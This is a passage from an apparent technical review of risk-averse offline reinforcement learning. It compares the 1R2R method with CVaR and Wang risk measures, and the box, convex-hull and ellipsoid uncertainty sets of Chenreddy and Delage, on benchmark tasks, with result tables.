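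Rigter and colleagues tried two ways of shifting the probability. With CVaR at α = 0.5, each of the five worst candidates gets a probability of 20 per cent and the others get none. The Wang measure, which comes from insurance pricing, gives the i-th worst of m candidates the probability

g(i/m) − g((i − 1)/m), with g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and a larger η means more caution. At η = 0.5, the worst of ten candidates gets 21.7 per cent and the best gets 3.7 per cent. In the running example, these weights give Upside 1.37, Safe 1 and Downside 0.83. The Wang measure is coherent, like CVaR, but it also gives Upside some credit for its score of 11.

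Each candidate comes from a randomly chosen model, so the spread among candidates includes both chance and disagreement. Suppose each model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A, the models' means vary with standard deviation σ_E, and value changes linearly with the next state at slope K. The normal formula for CVaR then applies to the combined spread, and the score is below the mean by

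|K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²) × φ(z_α)/α.

1R2R therefore treats randomness in the environment and disagreement between models alike if they have the same spread. Rigter and colleagues think a policy should avoid both, and they suggest separate settings for the two as future work. A designer worried about an unreliable reward model would need those separate settings.

The method uses dynamic risk, so risk aversion accumulates from step to step. Rigter and colleagues therefore chose mild settings, with α between 0.5 and 0.9. They evaluated the policies in stochastic environments by the average return over the worst tenth of runs.

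In one test, the policy must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. Waiting may bring a better rate but risks a forced sale at a bad one. In another test, the policy sets the doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the average return of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert.

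| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, average | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with Wang measure | 62.8 | 81.6 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
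| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

RAMBO is a robust method that makes the learned transitions pessimistic. CODAC learns the whole distribution of returns and lowers the values of unfamiliar actions.

In currency exchange, risk aversion doubled the score on the worst tenth of outcomes and lowered the average by about 21 points. CODAC did slightly better on the worst tenth. A single model did nearly as well as the ensemble, so most of the gain came from caution about the exchange rate rather than about errors in the models, and the result is weak evidence about reward uncertainty.

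In HIV treatment, risk aversion raised both the average score and the worst-tenth score, as one would expect if it kept the policy away from errors in the models. The size of the gain is uncertain because some training runs without risk aversion became unstable, and their worst-tenth scores had a standard deviation of 21.9. RAMBO's score of 52.5 is too close to 53.9 to show which method is better.

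The standard robot tasks are more relevant to reward uncertainty because nothing in them happens by chance, so caution can help only by guarding against errors in the models. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, 1R2R scored 92.9 with CVaR and 55.3 without risk aversion. Risk aversion made little difference on the corresponding dataset for HalfCheetah, a running robot, where 1R2R scored 65.6 with the Wang measure and 65.9 without it. On several other datasets, training without risk aversion diverged.

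### Mixed-quality data and the comparison with MOPO

Rigter and colleagues also applied random pushes of two strengths to two of the robots. They used three kinds of dataset: runs of a half-trained policy (medium), everything recorded while training that policy (medium-replay), and a mixture of half-trained and expert runs (medium-expert). The table averages their worst-tenth scores over the four combinations of robot and push strength.

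| Dataset | 1R2R with CVaR | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

CQL lowers the values of actions outside the dataset, and TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Neither estimates uncertainty, yet both did much better than 1R2R on the mixed data. Rigter and colleagues note that methods that learn a model of the environment have done poorly on such mixtures before. Another likely reason is that staying close to the data works well when the data include expert behaviour, just as a KL penalty works well when the reference policy is good. On the medium datasets, CQL's lead comes mostly from one task, where it scored 43.1 and 1R2R scored 19.4.

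The results do not isolate the effect of using 1R2R's rule instead of MOPO's, because the two programs also differ in other ways that can matter as much. MOPO's rule penalises the spread of predicted states, while 1R2R's uses the values of those states. When Rigter and colleagues trained 1R2R on simulated data alone, its worst-tenth score fell from 29.9 to 15.0 on one dataset and from 19.4 to 0.6 on another. In currency exchange, MOPO's score of 55.0 has a standard deviation of 22.2 across five training runs, more than twice the gap between its score and 1R2R's.

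Even MOPO's score on a single dataset varies between publications. For HalfCheetah with medium data, Rigter and colleagues took 42.3 from the original paper, while Bai and colleagues retrained MOPO on the current version of the data and got 73.1. Over the twelve robot datasets that both comparisons include, MOPO averages 36.7 in Rigter and colleagues' comparison and 49.4 in Bai and colleagues'.

Rigter and colleagues also tuned the methods online, by running the trained policies in the real environment and keeping the best settings for each dataset. A designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't do this, so the scores measure how well each method can perform with good settings, not how well a designer could choose them. The comparison between 1R2R and a version of it without risk aversion is easier to interpret, but it tests whether risk aversion helps, not whether a coherent risk measure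 beats a variance penalty.

### Changing the uncertainty set

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) comes closer to varying only the rule. Chenreddy and Delage start from SAC-N and consider only problems with finitely many actions. In each state, every value function gives a list of values, one per action. They build a set of plausible lists around these and score the policy by its lowest expected value over the set. They use this score both in the value targets and in training the policy.

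The experiments compare three shapes for the set of possible action values. The box lets each action's value vary separately between its lowest and highest estimate, which reproduces SAC-N. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the ensemble's N lists of action values, so the policy's score is its lowest expected value under any one of the N value functions. With the ellipsoid, the score is the mean of the policy's expected value across the ensemble minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

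In the earlier hedging example, A is worth 2 under the first function and 0 under the second, and B is worth 0 and 2. The box scores an even mix of A and B at 0 because it takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, while the hull and the ellipsoid score it at 1. In training, the box also produced less varied policies than the other two.

The box and the hull are coherent, but the ellipsoid usually is not. Chenreddy and Delage set the ellipsoid's size to cover 90 per cent of the lists. With two actions and normal estimates, this means subtracting about 2.15 standard deviations. Their smallest tests used 100 value functions, and with that number a standard-deviation penalty is guaranteed to be monotone only if the multiplier is at most about 0.1.

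Their benchmark also controls how cautious the policy that collected the data was. In a machine-replacement task with ten stages of wear, a risk-seeking operator replaces the machine from stage 9, a risk-neutral one from stage 7 and a risk-averse one from stage 6. Apart from the 10 per cent of actions chosen at random, the risk-averse operator's data contain no examples of running a badly worn machine, and more data of the same kind would do little to fill that gap. A reward model has the same problem when all its comparisons come from one cautious policy.

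The table gives the scores obtained with the least data, averaged over the three attitudes to risk. A score of 100 corresponds to the optimal policy in machine replacement and to a risk-neutral reference policy in CartPole and LunarLander.

| Task | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid, 90% | Policy that collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
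| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |

In RiverSwim, another small task, the scores were 47, 58 and 60. Replacing the box with the hull keeps the worst-case rule but applies it to the whole policy, which improved the score in three of the four tasks. Replacing the hull with the ellipsoid gives up guaranteed monotonicity, and it improved the score in all four. These results show no sign that violating monotonicity does harm.

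The ellipsoid may have done better partly because it was less cautious. For normal estimates, the lowest of 100 values is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.15 for the ellipsoid. A larger ellipsoid that covered all the lists scored 89 in machine replacement and 55 in RiverSwim, slightly worse than the smaller one. If the estimates were close to normal, monotonicity would hardly have mattered, because the rules would have differed mostly in how cautious they were.

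With more data, the differences nearly disappeared. With the largest datasets, the three shapes scored within one point of each other in every task except LunarLander, where they scored 98, 100 and 104. With a medium amount of data in machine replacement, the box slightly outscored the ellipsoid, 97 to 95. With the least data, in both machine replacement and CartPole, none of the three matched the policy that had collected the data, so copying that policy would have been better.

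Chenreddy and Delage also replaced the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network that gives a different plausible list of values for each random input. In LunarLander, each training pass took 0.10 seconds with the Epinet, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N and 0.56 for the ellipsoid with an ensemble.

The three ensemble versions ranked in the same order on all five Atari games, with average scores of 52.2 for the box, 58.8 for the hull and 61.8 for the ellipsoid. The Epinet version averaged 64.0. CQL and IQL (a method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions) both averaged 63.8 without estimating uncertainty, and one or the other scored highest in three of the games.
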